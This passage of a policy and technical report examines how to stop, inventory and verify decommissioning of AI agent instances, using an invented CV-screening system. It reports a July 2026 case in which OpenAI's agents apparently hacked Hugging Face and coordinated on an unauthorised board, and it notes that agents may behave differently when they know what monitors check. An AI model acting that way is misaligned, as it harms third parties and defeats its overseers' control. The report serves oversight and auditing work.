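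In the CV-screening example, the number of instances that stop depends on the software running them. Suppose the recruiter's button sends a stop command only to the orchestrator. In the agent framework, the 20 active sub-agents are part of the orchestrator's run, and each dormant one is a separate saved run. In both durable-execution tools, all 195 of the employer's sub-agents are children of the orchestrator, and the developer has kept the default settings.

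| Instances | Agent framework such as LangGraph | Temporal | Azure Durable Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 orchestrator | Stops | Stops | Stops after a short wait in the queue |
| 20 active sub-agents | Stop, though tool calls in progress may finish | Stop, though tool calls in progress may finish | Continue until they finish |
| 150 waiting for approval | Can still resume | End | Can still resume |
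| 25 with timers | Can still resume | End | Can still resume |
| 4 at the assessment firm | Depends on the firm | Depends on the firm | Depends on the firm |
| **Certain to stop or end** | **21** | **196** | **1** |

These totals follow from the documentation and Khan's tests, but nobody has run this exact system. Different settings would change them. If the option to terminate children were used at every level, the Azure total would also be 196. If the developer exempted the 150 waiting sub-agents in Temporal, the Temporal total would fall to 46.

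A provider could truthfully advertise a stop button with any of these products, but a button that leaves 195 sub-agents working or ready to resume would be hard to defend under the AI Act. The Temporal version comes closest to a halt because it ends 175 dormant instances outright. The employer would then have to restart the harmless reminders and any recommendations that turned out to be sound.

A button that blocked instances from acting but did not end them would suit the recruiter better. With SoundGate, the employer could cancel the faulty run and leave a run for reminders in place, if the developer had labelled the two separately. Someone could still inspect all 150 recommendations, but none could lead to a letter.

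### Requirements for a stop command

A provider's instructions for use or a supplier contract could include the following requirements. An auditor could test each one in an afternoon on a copy of the system.

- **The stop reaches every level of sub-agents, including those whose parent has already finished.** The auditor starts a chain of three sub-agents, lets the top one finish, presses stop and tries to wake the lowest.
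- **No sensitive action runs beside its own approval request.** The auditor has an agent request a rejection letter and a record update together, rejects both, and looks in the outgoing mail and the database.
- **The control panel shows "stop requested" until it has confirmation for each instance.** The auditor adds a slow tool that ignores cancellation, and checks that the panel does not report the system as stopped while the tool is working.
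- **An approval from before the stop does not count afterwards.** The auditor approves a recommendation, presses stop before the instance acts, lifts the stop and checks that the system asks again.
- **A tool that nobody has registered cannot act.** The auditor connects a new email tool without telling the gate, and confirms that its test message fails to leave.
- **Outside firms report how each task ended.** The auditor cancels a test task at the assessment firm and compares the firm's report with what arrived in the applicant database.

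## Whether a changing population of instances can be inventoried

Most of those tests use an instance the auditor has just created, so the auditor knows where to look for it. A recruiter who presses stop during a real fault depends on the company's own list of instances, if one exists. Nobody will think to check an instance missing from the list, and that instance may resume the next morning.

The AI Act's logging duty does not clearly require a list of instances, but regulators already expect organisations to keep inventories of AI systems, AI uses, models and software. If one of these inventories covered the employer's 150 paused sub-agents, legislators would not need to invent anything.

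### What existing inventories count

The AI Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems. Providers must usually register a system there before selling it or putting it into service if it has one of the uses in Annex III. The entry gives the system's name, purpose and status, such as "in service" or "recalled", but not the number of customers or instances. Public authorities must also register their own use of these systems, but private employers generally don't have to. The invented CV-screening system would therefore have one entry, and its provider could change the status to "recalled" while all 150 checkpoints were still in the employer's database.

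The US government counts uses of AI instead of systems. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires most federal agencies to list their AI use cases every year. A use case is a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency do its work, so an agency that screened applicants with 200 instances would report one use case.

A retired use appears in one more annual inventory, after which the agency may drop it but may never reuse its identifier. The ban on reuse would suit agent instances well, because if a new instance had the same label as an old one, an approval meant for the old one could wake the new one.

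Even the US federal inventory of AI uses, a much simpler count, has been hard to get right. The 2024 inventory first listed about 1,700 uses and later grew to 2,133, FedScoop reports, after several agencies had struggled to meet the deadline. The 2025 total was 3,611, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports growth of 105% from an early 2024 total of 1,757, while FedScoop reports growth of nearly 70%, apparently from the corrected total. The early list therefore lacked nearly a fifth of the uses in the corrected one.

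The entries have had gaps too. In an earlier audit of civilian agencies, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that fifteen agencies add required information to their inventories. A missing entry alone also doesn't show whether an agency has stopped using a system. For example, the FBI's use of Amazon's Rekognition software was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 one.

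Banks keep inventories of models, meaning statistical tools such as credit scores. US regulators replaced their guidance on these models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an inventory of models "under development or in use" as common industry practice. The 2011 guidance it replaced also covered recently retired models, so the new version is weaker on the point that matters for dormant agents. The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

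The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks covered by its supervisory statement SS1/23 to keep a comprehensive model inventory, partly to show which models depend on one another. A record of dependencies would be valuable for agents, since 150 paused instances may all hold scores from the same faulty run.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep an inventory of their software and hardware. The detailed rules require each asset's record to include a unique identifier, its location, its owner, the business functions it supports, its links to other assets and whether outside networks can reach it. Firms must update the inventory periodically and after every major change. An agent program is clearly a software asset. A paused instance might be one too, but a firm could reasonably treat 150 checkpoints as the contents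 of one database.

| Inventory | What one entry covers | What happens on retirement | Likely entries for a system of 200 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | A system | Its status changes | One |
| US federal inventory | A use | The agency lists it for one more year | One |
| US bank guidance | A model | The guidance does not mention retired models | None, because it excludes agentic AI |
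| EU financial firms' asset inventory | A piece of software or hardware | The firm updates the inventory | A few, such as the agent program, the database and the scheduler |

None of the four requires a count of agent instances. The asset inventory comes closest, and its fields would be a good start for a register of instances. But a financial firm could follow the rules without knowing how many of its agents were waiting to resume.

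### What organisations know about their own agents

Researchers count agents by product, as in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that run autonomously have no documented way to do so: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

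For many business products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs. They did not test the products' behaviour, so some of these controls may exist but be undocumented. Where they don't exist, customers cannot list their paused runs.

Surveys suggest that many companies lack a complete list even of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered unknown agents, and 41% had done so more than once. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Yet 68% reported high confidence in their view of the agents they had, so at least half of the respondents were highly confident despite having discovered unknown agents within the year.

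Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for this survey and helped write the questions. The announcement was also slightly misleading in stating that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, because a company that has discovered an agent now knows about it. The figure is better evidence that companies' past lists of agents were incomplete than that their current lists are incomplete.

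The Cloud Security Alliance ran another survey with Strata, an identity software company, which asked about registries directly:

| Registry of agents | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Updated in real time | 21% |
| Not updated in real time | 32% |
| Planned within a year | 32% |
| None | 8% |
| Unsure | 9% |

Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in every environment, the Cloud Security Alliance found in the same survey. A third survey, of 228 professionals, found that responsibility for agents' access was fragmented, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*

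The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the security professionals who answer surveys about agents may not be typical. The surveys also cover agents in general, so a respondent could count a product with 150 paused instances as one agent. Lists of instances are therefore probably rarer than these figures suggest.

### Tracing the agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how long it can take to connect agents with their owner, even when the owner is one of the largest AI companies. These dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*:

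| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | OpenAI's agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved |
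| 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work using that family of models |
| 29 | They find one more version of the model and shut it down |

Tracing the agents took nine days from their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and four days from the announcement. On the 17th, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim.

The usual figure of 1,200 agents includes only those that exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the independent reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July. Agents had first posted such messages in May.

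OpenAI made the connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

Once investigators had a server name or a time, they could have used a register of instances to look up which instances matched and who was responsible for them. The register would not have prevented the attack, and OpenAI could not have learned from it that its agents were attacking someone. For Hugging Face to look up the instances too, the agents' requests would have needed a label that outsiders could read. Such labels are uncommon. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven publish stable details by which websites can recognise them, and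 six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. Even if labels were common, an agent using stolen credentials would presumably not include one.

The last row of the timeline is the most relevant to a stop duty. OpenAI had every reason to find all the models in that family, but it did not find one low-traffic model until six days after the reported shutdown. A paused instance may be even harder to find because it has no traffic.

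### What an instance register should contain

Engineers have designed registries for agents, but mostly for a different purpose. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes one built on Amazon's agent platform and tried with six human resources agents. Each agent moves through five states: draft, approved, published, deprecated and retired. It needs good test results to advance, and the software flags any published agent that nobody has evaluated for seven days. Each new version gets its own record with a link to the version it replaces.

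The registry would work well for deciding which agents a company should use, but it lists agents and versions, not their runs. Its rule for retirement would also miss dormant instances. A deprecated agent can be retired once a grace period has ended, its users have moved to another agent and it has no active traffic. In one scenario, Kang and Wang set the grace period at 30 days. An instance that had waited 31 days for an approval would create no traffic, so the registry could mark its agent as retired while the instance could still resume.

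An instance register needs an entry for the run itself. The example below is one of the employer's 150 paused sub-agents.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A label that nobody reuses, and the shared identity under which the instance runs | Instance 412, under the screening identity |
| Parent | Whatever started it, and the person who authorised the chain | The orchestrator, authorised by the head of recruitment |
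| Owner | The person who can stop or restart it, and a deputy | The recruiter on duty |
| Purpose | Its task, and whether the use is high-risk | Score one applicant; high-risk |
| State | Running, paused, scheduled, saved, orphaned or retired, and since when | Paused since 1:40 p.m. |
| Permissions | What it can do now, and what it could renew on waking | Read one application; send one letter if approved |
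| Saved state | Every place that holds a copy, including backups | The checkpoint database and last night's backup |
| Wake-up triggers | Every event that could make it resume | A recruiter's approval |
| Expiry | When it loses the ability to resume without a new decision | Friday at 5 p.m. |

The parent field is necessary because, as Surapani and colleagues note, a sub-agent can have its own memory and credentials. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a human. Sharma and Shah would record the parent, scope and expiry of each permission that one agent passes to another. The recruiter could then look up every instance descended from the two o'clock run, including those whose immediate parent had already ended.

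The trigger field is the most useful field in a stop. Someone could search it for every instance due to wake before nine the next morning, which neither a list of agents nor a list of running processes would show. The field also has to include less obvious triggers, such as a usage limit that resets overnight.

A register like this would be useful to attackers, so it should refer to credentials without containing them. It should also identify applicants by case number, because a list of paused instances could otherwise reveal who was about to be rejected.

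People cannot keep a register of instances by hand, and agents' own reports are unreliable. The simplest arrangement is for the login service to refuse credentials to any instance without an entry, and to check again when an instance resumes. If someone loads a copied checkpoint on a second server, the copy needs its own entry before it can do anything. Agents that use a recruiter's own login would still avoid the check.

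The register should also record each start, pause and retirement as it happens, because occasional snapshots miss short-lived instances. If ten sub-agents start every minute and each lasts three minutes, 600 start in an hour but only about 30 exist at any moment, so an hourly snapshot would include about 5% of them. Snapshots work much better for dormant instances, provided that they cover the checkpoint database as well as running programs. An instance that waits two days for an approval would appear in about 48 hourly snapshots. Rapid turnover is therefore a limited obstacle to finding dormant instances, because the instances that change fastest are rarely the ones that resume days later.

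### When one record can cover many instances

Software can easily store 1,000 entries for a large coding run, but no overseer will read them. OMB faced a similar problem with office software. It considers it "impracticable" to require an individual report on every instance of AI in commercial products, so agencies may report 20 common uses collectively. These include transcribing meetings, drafting documents and sorting help-desk requests. An agency must still report any high-impact use individually, even one of the 20. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) publishes the individual and collective lists separately.

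One of the 20 is generating code, which is the main use of large agent systems. An agency's largest population of agents might therefore appear as a single line in its inventory.

A register of instances could likewise use one record for a whole class. That would be reasonable if the instances have the same owner, purpose and permissions, if one command can stop them all, and if none leaves a checkpoint or timer in place after its run. An instance should get its own record if it pauses for longer than a set period, such as an hour, if it gains a permission that the others lack, or if it holds a decision about a particular person.

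In the CV-screening system, the 20 active sub-agents could share a record while they work. The 150 paused ones need separate entries, because each holds a recommendation about one applicant and a recruiter may want to release some and block others. The 25 reminders could share a record that lists all 25 wake-up times, as long as nobody needs to cancel only some of them. For the four instances at the assessment firm, the employer might only be able to keep a class record with the number the firm reports, a contact and the access it has granted, unless its contract entitles it to more information.

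Companies could abuse class records by defining a class as broadly as "all recruitment agents". To prevent this, the software should keep every member's label and produce the full list on request. The overseer could then read the class record instead of 1,000 entries and still be able to identify every instance.

### Checking the register against a second list

A register doesn't show which instances are missing from it, but an auditor can estimate how many are by comparing it with a list from another source, such as the login service's log of credentials. The comparison requires each instance to have its own credential, or at least its own label in the log.

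Suppose the register has 180 entries, the credential log shows 160 instances, and 144 appear in both. The register therefore includes 144 of the 160 instances in the log, or 90%. If it is equally good at finding instances that are not in the log, its 180 entries are 90% of the total, which must be about 200. The general formula is:

estimated total = (entries in the first list × entries in the second list) / entries in both

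Here that gives 180 × 160 / 144 = 200. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

| | In the credential log | Not in the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the register | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Not in the register | 16 | About 4 | About 20 |
| Total | 160 | About 40 | About 200 |

The two lists together contain 196 different instances, so about four are in neither. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from 196 to about 205. The auditor also learns, without estimating, that 16 instances had credentials but no entry, and should investigate those first.

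The estimate depends on the two lists missing instances for unrelated reasons. Suppose a technician restores 30 old instances from a backup. The agent program registers only new instances, and these 30 use stored tokens that never pass through the login service. Both lists therefore miss them for the same reason, which is that they were restored from old state. There are now 230 instances, but the three numbers in the formula have not changed, so the estimate is still 200.

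A weaker connection also makes the estimate too low. Suppose registered instances have four-to-one odds of being in the log, as in the table, but unregistered ones have odds of only four to five. The 16 unregistered instances in the log would then imply another 20 outside it, instead of four, for a total of 216. The auditor cannot detect the error from the two lists, because the 20 are in neither.

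Dormancy is a likely cause of such a connection. An instance that has done nothing for a month is easy to leave out of a register and may not have used a credential recently. In the invented figures below, there are 100 running and 100 dormant instances, and within each group the two lists miss instances independently.

| Group | In the register | In the log | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
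| Running | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Dormant | 50 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Both groups combined | 140 | 110 | 91 | About 169 |

The combined estimate is 31 short of the actual 200 instances because both lists are less likely to include dormant ones. Estimating active and dormant instances separately gives the correct total. An auditor should therefore never accept a single figure for the whole system, since it can seem accurate even when most of the error is among the instances that a stop is most likely to miss.

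Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If nine of the 144 shared instances have different labels in the two lists, the auditor will count only 135 matches and estimate a total of 213. The estimate will also be too high if one list is an hour older than the other, because instances will have started and ended in between. Both lists should describe the same moment, and the auditor should remove retired instances from each before comparing them.

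The best second list of dormant instances probably comes from the systems that store and schedule them. A scan of the checkpoint database and the scheduler finds instances that have never used a credential, though it misses a copy on someone's laptop. Bills from the model provider are good evidence of running instances but useless for finding paused ones, which incur no charges.

An auditor can also plant test instances without telling the people who maintain the register. If the register includes 18 of 20 planted instances, it probably includes about 90% of similar instances. The estimate applies only to similar instances, and ordinary new ones are the easiest to record, so the 20 should include an orphan, an instance restored from an old backup and one whose parent has ended.

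### Requirements for an instance register

An authority or an auditor could check each of these on a working system:

- No instance starts or resumes with usable credentials unless it has an entry. The auditor restores an old checkpoint on a spare server and tries to make it act.
- The overseer can list every instance from one run, and everything that could wake before a given time, within ten minutes. The auditor asks for both lists on a busy afternoon.
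- Every class record has a current count and the label of each member. The auditor picks a class and looks for one member that has been paused for longer than the limit.
- At set intervals, the company compares the register with a list from a different source, separately for running and dormant instances, and explains every mismatch. The auditor repeats one comparison from the original data.
- The register keeps the entries of retired instances, with the evidence of their retirement, for at least as long as the related logs. The auditor tries to create a new instance with an old label.
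- Someone other than the register's maintainers plants test instances at least once a year. The auditor checks which kinds the register missed and whether the company has fixed the cause.

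## What would prove that instances have been decommissioned

A register can list an instance as retired while an action it started can still take effect. Suppose a sub-agent in the invented CV-screening system has reserved a paid slot at a testing centre and put a confirmation in the centre's message queue. The recruiter presses stop. The system confirms the cancellation, the sub-agent's access token stops working and its process ends. The testing centre then reads the message, books the applicant in and charges the employer.

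Zhu and Wang give an example of this kind, in which a queued message and a reservation survive all three events. They argue that the three together do not prove retirement, because none of them affects work that another company has already accepted. Revoking the token may not even cut off the sub-agent's own sub-agents. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) points out that under OAuth, the usual standard for giving software access to online services, a revocation request covers one token at a time and does not cascade to others.

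### Retiring a permission step by step

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that would prove something narrower than "everything has stopped", namely that one source of authority can cause no further action. They call this root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, such as the head of recruitment's permission to screen applicants. The protocol works as follows:

1. A central ledger retires the current version of the permission, say version 1. From then on, no agent can use version 1 to issue a new permission or enlarge an old one. The ledger also freezes a list of every service that could act on version 1 and every message already sent under it.
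2. The software finds all the work that depends on version 1. An agent with a second, independent source of authority may continue, but only if the system authorises its remaining task afresh under that source.
3. Each service that can act, such as the mail server, installs a fence, which is a rule to refuse anything that relies on version 1. Until the fence is in place, work that was already under way can still get through, so the service issues a receipt for each action it accepted before then.
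4. The software traces every message in transit. Each message has its own number and must end up accepted by a listed service, refused by a fence or expired.
5. Each service sends a signed statement of what it found, and a separate verifier combines the statements into a verdict.

| Verdict | When the verifier returns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed service has a fence, and all work under the old permission has a known outcome | The mail server has receipts for two letters it accepted earlier and refuses the rest |
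| Not quiescent | Something can still act, or acted after the fence | A timer is still set to send a letter at nine |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The assessment firm has not replied |

The verifier cannot change either of the other verdicts to "quiescent" on the basis of a timeout, repeated attempts or an agent's assurance that it has stopped. If it finds a live timer and also lacks the assessment firm's reply, it returns "not quiescent", so that the missing reply does not obscure the live timer.

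"Indeterminate" may be the most useful verdict, because a company under pressure to confirm a shutdown will be tempted to take silence as proof that it succeeded. Sometimes it is the only correct verdict. If an outside service can neither list its pending work nor install a fence, the employer sees the same evidence whether or not a delayed action remains there. The employer cannot solve this with better software, but it could with a contract that requires the service to provide a list or a fence.

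A quiescent verdict covers the retired permission but not the instance's saved state, so somebody could still issue version 2 of the permission and load one of the 150 checkpoints under it. To decommission the instance, the employer would need a quiescent verdict for every permission the instance could use and a lasting block on resuming it.

Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, considers decommissioning from the auditor's perspective. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee sorts the evidence about a decommissioned agent into authority, execution, commitments and operational state, and checks what a company submits against a declared standard. Zhu and Wang's protocol retires the agent and collects evidence that a verifier like Lee's could then check.

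### Why idle is not the same as finished

Since at least 1980, computer scientists have worked on a related problem called termination detection, which is how to tell when a computation spread over many machines has finished. Even when every machine is idle, a message still in transit could restart one. In a method by Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten, each machine reports back to the machine that gave it work only once it is idle and every machine it gave work to has reported back. The computation is over when the machine that began it has received reports from all the machines it contacted.

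Friedemann Mattern's methods from 1987 count messages instead, but matching totals of sent and received messages do not prove that all work has stopped. Suppose an auditor asks three services in turn how many messages each has sent and received. The mail service answers first and reports none. The scheduler then sends the mail service a message, and the mail service responds by sending one to a printing firm. The auditor now asks the printing firm, which has received one message, and the scheduler, which has sent one. The totals match, but the message counted as sent is not the one counted as received, and the mail service may still be working. Mattern solves this by counting again and accepting the result only if the totals have not changed. Zhu and Wang avoid the problem by matching each numbered message rather than comparing totals.

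Termination detection would have to be changed to work for dormant agents, because it assumes that an idle machine stays idle unless a message arrives from another part of the computation. If the employer's 150 instances were all waiting for approval and no messages were in transit, the computation would count as finished, even though a recruiter's click could wake any of them.

Requiring the whole computation to end can also be too strict. A document-checking agent may still be checking documents for new staff when the old screening permission can no longer cause any action. Zhu and Wang therefore test whether the old permission can still cause an action, regardless of what is running.

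### How well the protocol has worked

Zhu and Wang built a version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to carry out the action anyway.

| What the researchers did | Cases | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Went ahead |
| Cancelled the work and retired the permission | 1 | Went ahead |
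| Cancelled the work, retired the permission and installed a fence | 2 | The fence blocked it |

The fence also held in one case where the system restarted and another where a process used outdated information. In two further cases, a service could not supply its evidence or had no fence, and the verifier correctly returned "indeterminate".

All 17 cases matched the researchers' predictions. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered. In one altered record, a message was recorded as leaving after the permission had ended. The researchers also recalculated the digital fingerprints that would have revealed the tampering, so the checker could detect the changes only by finding that the recorded events made no sense.

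These results show that the software follows its design, but not that it would work on an employer's systems. The tests used stand-ins for mail queues and agent protocols and did not involve any outside service. The same researchers designed the protocol, chose the cases and set the expected results. Their mathematical proof that the verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent" depends on the list of services being complete, which is the hardest condition for a company to meet.

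*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports the same kind of gap in widely used software. NATS, which passes messages between programs, can show no stored or pending messages while work it has already handed out can still publish a result. An auditor who checked only the queue would conclude that no work was left.

Kafka stores streams of data for other programs to read. Santos-Grueiro at first assumed, again wrongly, that a revocation in Kafka was complete once every server had applied it. In a test, a request that a server had approved earlier still wrote its data afterwards. Santos-Grueiro then added a gate that refuses new requests under the revoked permission and reports completion only after earlier ones have finished. This worked for the one kind of write tested. The examples were chosen for variety, so they do not show how common such gaps are, but an auditor clearly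 has to follow each action to the last point at which something could prevent it.

### Running a stop drill

A company can gather much of this evidence by stopping a copy of its system and timing the shutdown. Liu and colleagues found that tool calls can still succeed after a receiver has acknowledged a revocation, and they provide a standard for such a drill. The auditor chooses the control points, test actions and observation period before the drill begins. The revocation is complete only if every control point has confirmed the block and independent records show that none of the test actions took effect during that period.

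Liu and colleagues showed why the independent records matter by applying weaker rules to eight of their own test cases. Treating a stored revocation notice as proof gave the wrong answer in seven cases, and relying on the control points' own confirmations gave the wrong answer in five. Liu and colleagues also count a failure as a failure regardless of later evidence. If a letter goes out during the drill and the mail server confirms the block a minute later, the employer has still failed.

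The auditor should time the stop until the last action takes effect. If the control panel shows "stopped" after four seconds, the last service installs its fence after three minutes and the last letter goes out after seven, the stop took seven minutes. The observation period also has to be longer than the longest timer. An hour-long drill at 2 p.m. would miss all 25 of the employer's reminders if they were due the next morning, so the auditor should move the copy's clock forward by a day, and then by a month.

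Stopping an agent can trigger other work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Software that replaces a crashed orchestrator works in much the same way. Staff have to disable such triggers before they stop the agent, and the drill should include at least one trigger that the auditor has planted.

The auditor should also try to wake retired instances. *Lingering Authority* (2026), an earlier paper by Santos-Grueiro, has a good design for this test. A test agent receives a temporary permission and uses it once, the system withdraws the permission, and the agent tries to use it again. The first use has to succeed, because a later refusal proves little if the attempt would have failed anyway. For a retired instance, the auditor would try each route that could once have woken it, including a late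 approval and a copied checkpoint under a new label. The test copy needs a stand-in for the mail server, or a successful attempt could send a real applicant a rejection.

#### Records that agents cannot change

The records of a drill are poor evidence if the system under test can edit them. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes preventing both the agents and the control being tested from altering the evidence or the pass mark. It also proposes withholding the findings from the agents, because a capable agent that knows what the monitors look for may behave differently.

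*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) would require separate evidence that the operator sent a stop command, that each target received it, that the target applied it and that the intended effect followed. The document is one researcher's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no official standing. Evidence about one target does not show what happened to the others, so the employer would need 200 results for 200 instances if each had to receive the command separately.

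Under Abak's rules, a record is not independent if the party it is meant to check could rewrite it, even with a different signing key or process name. A missing reply is not evidence either way. The system should record, for example, that no reply had arrived by three o'clock, so that someone can follow up.

### How many instances to test

Suppose an auditor picks 60 of the employer's 200 retired instances at random, tries to wake each one and fails every time. Some of the other 140 might still be able to resume. If there were eight such survivors, the chance that the sample would miss them all is:

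(140/200) × (139/199) × … × (133/193) ≈ 5.4%

If nine instances survived, the chance that all 60 checks would come back clean is 3.7%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor can rule out nine or more survivors but not eight. If the system had 1,000 instances, 60 clean checks would not rule out even 47 survivors.

| Clean checks among 200 instances | Survivors still possible at 95% confidence |
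|---|---|
| 60 | Up to 8 |
| 90 | Up to 4 |
| 155 | 1 |
| 190 | 0 |

Even these figures hold only if checking a survivor always reveals it. If the auditor's attempts would wake only 80% of the instances that can resume, 60 clean checks allow up to 10 survivors. The sample also comes from the register, so it cannot include unregistered instances.

Sampling is a poor way to prove that something is absent, and software can test 200 instances almost as easily as 60. The employer should therefore test all of them automatically and sample only for slow work, such as comparing an instance's retirement record with an outside firm's files. Even then, every instance of the riskiest kinds should be checked. A random sample of 60 would include only seven or eight of the 25 instances with timers, and if three of those 25 had timers that could still go off, the sample would miss all three about a third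 of the time.

### What to delete and what to keep

Deleting an instance's saved state makes the instance much harder to resume but may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Official advice does not always distinguish disabling an instance from erasing its records. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* tells government agencies to shut down each agent's processes, decommission its data or memory, and make sure that its tools and logs "are properly removed or repurposed". A technician could read this as permission to delete logs that an investigator needs. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across the internet, makes this distinction more clearly, because revoking a participant does not erase its past records.

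EU law requires employers to keep some data and delete other data. Under the AI Act, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 18 requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. That documentation describes the system's design and testing, so the ten-year rule does not require employers to keep 150 applicants' checkpoints. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to erase personal data they no longer need, and a checkpoint that contains a CV is personal data.

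The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act's six-month period applies unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. These exceptions matter most when a system has gone wrong. An applicant who thinks the system penalised a career break will need the scores to prove it, and probably other applicants' scores for comparison. If the employer deleted everything the week after the recruiter pressed stop, it would destroy evidence that the applicant could use against it.

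Applicants can also ask an employer to restrict their data instead of erasing it if they need it for a legal claim. The employer may then store the data but can otherwise use it only for a few purposes, such as that claim. This is a good model for an investigation, because the saved state remains available as evidence while no agent may load it. Technicians can enforce it by treating the things that let an instance act differently from those that explain what it did:

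| What the instance leaves behind | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Credentials, timers and subscriptions | Disable them at once, and record what they were |
| The checkpoint | Copy it to a read-only archive that the agent program cannot open, then delete the original |
| Logs | Keep them for at least six months, and longer if there is a claim |
| The applicant's data in the archive | Erase it when the investigation and any claims are over |
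| The instance's label | Keep it for as long as any backup could contain the instance |

The employer needs to keep the label in the last row even after deleting the instance. If a technician restores an old backup, the system needs a list of retired instances to recognise and block any that reappear. The label can be a random number that reveals nothing about the applicant.

### What persists after the last instance has gone

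Even after an employer has properly retired all 200 instances, their faulty scores may remain in the applicant database. Next year's agents or recruiters would then read those scores and could reject people because of them. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls such remnants debris and divides them into six kinds, which the examples below apply to the CV-screening system.

| Kind of debris | What persists | Example |
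|---|---|---|
| Data | Records that the system distorted | Low scores in old applicants' files |
| Procedural | Ways of working built around the system | A form that still asks for an AI score |
| Capability | Lost human skill | Recruiters who no longer know how to assess a CV themselves |
| Equity | Harm that nobody has put right | Applicants who never got a fair review |
| Accountability | Repairs that nobody is responsible for | The employer and the vendor each expect the other to contact applicants |
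| Legitimacy | Lost public trust | Good candidates who no longer apply |

One of Frimpong's two cases, Amazon's experimental hiring tool, is close to this example. Amazon developed the tool between 2014 and 2017, and it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project, but nobody outside the company knows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters judged people afterwards. Frimpong accepts that any such effect is an inference and treats the lack of evidence as part of the problem.

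The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used a self-learning system to flag possible fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021. Reports that year indicated fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The authority did much of this harm while the system was running, so the case shows more clearly that switching a system off doesn't repair earlier harm than that a withdrawn system keeps causing new harm.

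Data debris is the easiest kind to include in an audit of agents, because someone can search for every record the retired instances wrote. The employer could then correct the scores or at least mark them as unreliable. Habits and lost skills are harder to measure, and it would be unreasonable to delay an instance's retirement until recruiters had relearned how to read CVs.

Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing an AI system, which includes archiving its decisions, reviewing incidents, giving affected people a way to appeal and naming someone responsible for the remaining risk. Companies have a reason to avoid this because they would be collecting evidence against themselves. Frimpong admits that few would volunteer and suggests that regulators or large customers require it. Frimpong also proposes some legal protection for companies that report their failures honestly, as in aviation.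 That protection would need limits, because a rejected applicant should not lose a discrimination claim just because the employer was candid.

### Who could carry out the audit

The AI Act does not guarantee an independent check of any of this. Under Article 43, providers of most systems listed in Annex III, including recruitment systems, assess their own compliance before they sell the system. National authorities can investigate later.

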